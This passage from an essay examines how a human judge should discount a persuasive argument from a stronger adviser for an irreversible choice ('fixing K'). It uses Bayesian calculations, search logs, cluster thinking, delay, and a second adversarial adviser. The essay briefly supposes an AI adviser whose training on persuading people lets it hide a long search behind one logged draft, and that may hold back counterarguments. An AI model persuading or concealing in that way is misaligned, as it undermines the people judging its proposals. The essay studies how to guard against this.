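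Simply hiding the conclusion helps much less. The adviser chose premises that look acceptable one at a time, which is how a judge who can't see the conclusion will assess them. Hiding it also prevents a judge who has good evidence against the conclusion from using that evidence to doubt the premises. Ratings made this way are therefore useful as a first reading, which the judge should be free to revise.

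The philosopher Nick Beckstead, in *Common sense as a prior*, recommends giving more weight to what people believe and less to the reasons they offer, since people can have good habits that they explain badly. One of his examples is a Javanese folk remedy for night blindness. Villagers dripped the juice of roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes, then fed the child the rest of the liver, which they didn't consider part of the treatment. The liver supplied the vitamin A the children needed, but anyone who had judged the remedy by the villagers' theory would have rejected it. Beckstead acknowledges that some very successful people disagree, including the investor Ray Dalio, who wrote that he cared about others' reasoning but never much about their conclusions.

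### Ask how the adviser searched

Scientists who *preregister* a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. This makes it harder to run twenty analyses and report the most striking one as if it were the only one. Similarly, a judge and an adviser can agree, before the adviser starts, how many drafts it may write and how it will choose among them, and a third party can keep a log of the drafts.

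How the adviser chooses a draft matters as much as how many drafts the adviser writes. If the adviser writes 200 drafts and presents one at random, a pass is as strong evidence as it would be if there had been only one draft, and the judge's credence should rise to 0.71. If the adviser instead uses a model of the judge to find the draft most likely to pass, the judge's credence should rise only to 0.43.

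A limit on drafts makes a passing argument more informative but also makes good arguments harder to find. With a limit of 20 drafts, a passing argument should raise the judge's credence to 0.68, but the adviser has only a one in three chance of finding one, even if fixing K is right.

The rule fails if the adviser searches off the record, for example by drafting in private before the log begins. With an AI adviser, much of the search may have happened in training. A system that developers rewarded for persuading thousands of people has already learned which arguments fail. Its log may truthfully show a single draft, but that draft can still result from a long search, so the judge shouldn't treat it as worth 0.71.

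### Don't let one chain carry the decision

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, describes two ways of making a decision. *Sequence thinking* means breaking a question into steps, making a best guess at each, and accepting whatever follows. *Cluster thinking* means considering the question from several perspectives, working out which decision each one supports, and limiting the weight given to any uncertain perspective.

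Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for various doubts, in this example dividing the vaccination figure by 4 and the space figure by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, and guesses about the number of future lives can easily make it that much higher. A cluster thinker counts the space estimate as one point in that charity's favour. However large the estimate is, it can't outweigh better-supported points for vaccination, such as a stronger organisation and the track record of similar charities.

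Karnofsky admits that it can look odd to tell someone he sees no problem with their reasoning but still isn't giving it much weight. Evidence that makes the argument less uncertain would change his mind. He compares the situation to being drunk and thinking of a clever reason to jump from a height. A drunk person has to use their impaired judgment to correct for the drink, so a firm limit is safer. The judge is sober, but is in a similar position with an adviser who reasons better than they do.

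The limit has a basis in probability. Suppose the judge thinks there is a one in four chance that the argument would have seemed convincing whether or not its conclusion was true. The probability that it would seem convincing is then at least 1/4 if the conclusion is false and at most 1 if it is true, so the likelihood ratio can't be more than 4, however good the argument looks. By itself, the adviser's argument could raise this judge's probability for the conclusion from 0.2 to 0.5 at most.

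Beckstead's main proposal also limits how much a single argument should change your mind. He recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. These people should be trustworthy by standards that many others would accept, not just people who impress you. He imagines the world's smartest creationist debating an ordinary student who believes in evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change their mind, since they know that some people on either side could out-argue them.

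A comment under Beckstead's post agrees that common sense is a good place to start, but objects that the post often treats it as if nothing could overturn it. Common sense is also a doubtful guide to K. Beckstead himself thinks people don't try very hard to be accurate about politics, religion and philosophy. Karnofsky likewise warns that preferring what seems normal can make people conform to very bad beliefs. He was slow to accept several ideas he now regards as extremely important, including the case for giving to poor countries instead of rich ones, because he took them for naive chains of logic. Their supporters had investigated the steps more thoroughly than he realised.

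Other kinds of support helped persuade him about aid. He learned that people he respected agreed, that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped eradicate smallpox. None of these strengthened a particular premise, but together they made the conclusion less dependent on any one premise.

A judge who asks the adviser for several separate arguments may get much less protection than this, because an adviser who searches long enough can find several even if fixing K is wrong. Support is worth more when the adviser had no part in choosing it.

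### Wait for the missing counterargument

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century, argued that we shouldn't yet accept a theory we can't refute, because the opposite theory may exist without anyone having discovered it. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, excerpted in LibreTexts' *Pyrrhonism*, he points out that the theory itself was there to be found before the founder of its school was born, though nobody could yet see that it was sound.

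Moti Mizrahi's *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* lists philosophical theories that looked defensible until someone thought of a serious objection. Judging by the works he cites, that could take a few years or many decades. In 1946, A. J. Ayer restated his test for whether a sentence is meaningful, and Alonzo Church published an objection in 1949. Saul Kripke's objections to Bertrand Russell's 1905 theory of names appeared in a 1980 book. Mizrahi concludes that we should probably not believe our current philosophical theories, and that answering known objections to a theory is no evidence for it, because there is always likely to be another objection.

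Mizrahi's list is itself selected, since he chose theories that ran into trouble. If false theories are more likely to have objections that critics can find, a theory that survives a serious search for objections gains some support. An undiscovered objection also doesn't necessarily make a belief unreasonable. Philosophers use Gilbert Harman's examples to support the view that it does, but Goldberg argues in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman would have accepted only that evidence we don't have can undermine knowledge.

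Sextus's reply also works against every argument, good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* describes sceptics of his school as skilled at finding an equal and opposing argument for any argument they met. They suspended judgment as a result, and Sextus says that they lived by their feelings and the customs and laws of their country. In a city that kept slaves, those would have included the customs of slavery.

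The reply is much stronger when nobody can undo the act, as with fixing K, because a counterargument found afterwards will be useless. Karnofsky similarly thinks that the more harmful an act is in itself, the more robust the case for its distant benefits should be.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) wants humanity to hold off on irreversible choices based on what people currently think their values are. Dai lists plausible-sounding philosophical arguments among the things that easily lead people astray, and thinks people greatly overrate their own competence at philosophy. Dai wants to protect the conditions that have nevertheless allowed people to make moral progress over a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord agrees, and sees the idea as part of the Long Reflection, his own proposal that humanity should think carefully before settling its future. But he is wary of making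 the process too formal because it might get stuck.

### What delay costs

Waiting can do harm too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a post about the paper, he stresses that it leaves out other important factors. The comparison doesn't carry over directly, because leaving K open to revision won't kill anyone, but the judge still has to consider what happens in the meantime.

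One danger is that other arguers will start trying to persuade people. A commenter under Dai's post suggests tying future decisions to the values of people in 2026, which is close to what the adviser proposes for K. The commenter thinks that if almost everyone later held values that people today would hate, the cause would probably be some all-consuming ideology. But the commenter acknowledges that earlier civilisations would have used the same rule to preserve the obedience of wives to husbands.

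A simple calculation shows when it is worth acting now. Let p be the credence that fixing K is right, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Let s be the chance that K can still be fixed after the wait. Finally, let r be the chance that the judge will then approve if fixing K is right, and w the chance that they will approve if it is wrong. Acting now is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and waiting is worth s[prG − (1 − p)wL]. Acting now is therefore better if

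p / (1 − p) > (L / G) × (1 − sw) / (1 − sr).

The table gives the credence a judge needs before acting now. All the inputs are guesses, and w is 0.1 throughout.

| Situation | If L equals G | If L is nine times G |
|---|---|---|
| K will probably survive the wait, and the judge will learn from it (s = 0.95, r = 0.8) | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| K will probably be lost during the wait (s = 0.3, r = 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.92 |
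| K will probably survive, but the judge will learn nothing (s = 0.95, r = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last row describes a judge whom a correct argument would never persuade. Such a judge is as unlikely to approve a right proposal as a wrong one, so waiting has the same result as refusing. To benefit from a delay, the judge should decide beforehand what they are waiting for, such as evidence about how past codes fared when people revised them.

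### A judgment about K

Suppose the judge uses these rules together. The adviser's log lists 200 drafts for fixing K, which the adviser chose by predicting the judge's reactions. The judge asks the adviser to search equally hard for a case against it, and the adviser reports that 200 more drafts produced nothing that would pass.

| What the judge takes into account | Where the number comes from | Credence that fixing K is right |
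|---|---|---|
| The record of earlier moral codes | A guess based on history | 0.20 |
| An argument that passes, chosen from 200 drafts | The log, plus guessed pass rates of 2% and 0.2% | 0.43 |
| No argument against found in 200 drafts | The adviser's report, taken at face value | 0.97 |
| An even chance that the adviser held back | A guess | 0.55 |
| A one in four chance that the judge's checks are worthless here | A guess | 0.42 |

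In the last row, the checks are worthless because 2% of drafts pass them whether or not their conclusion is true. With a credence of 0.42 in the conclusion, the judge can't keep all five premises at 0.9. Given the question about past generations, most of the extra doubt should probably go on the first premise. If the judge lowers that premise to 0.6 and keeps the others at 0.9, the chance that all five are true is 0.39, assuming they are independent. This is consistent with 0.42 for the conclusion.

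This is below every figure in the table on delay, so the judge should not fix K now unless a wrong decision would do less harm than a right one would do good. But the guess about the adviser's honesty matters a lot, and the judge can rely on it less by asking a second adviser to look for the case against and rewarding that adviser for finding one.

If the second adviser really tries, and its drafts are independent of the first adviser's, the same guesses imply about a 75% chance that 200 drafts will produce an argument that passes. The judge's credence would fall to 0.25 if the second adviser finds such an argument and rise to 0.96 if it doesn't. At 0.96, the first row of the table on delay implies that a judge who thinks a mistake would do no more harm than success would do good should fix K, while one who thinks the harm would be nine times the benefit should still wait.
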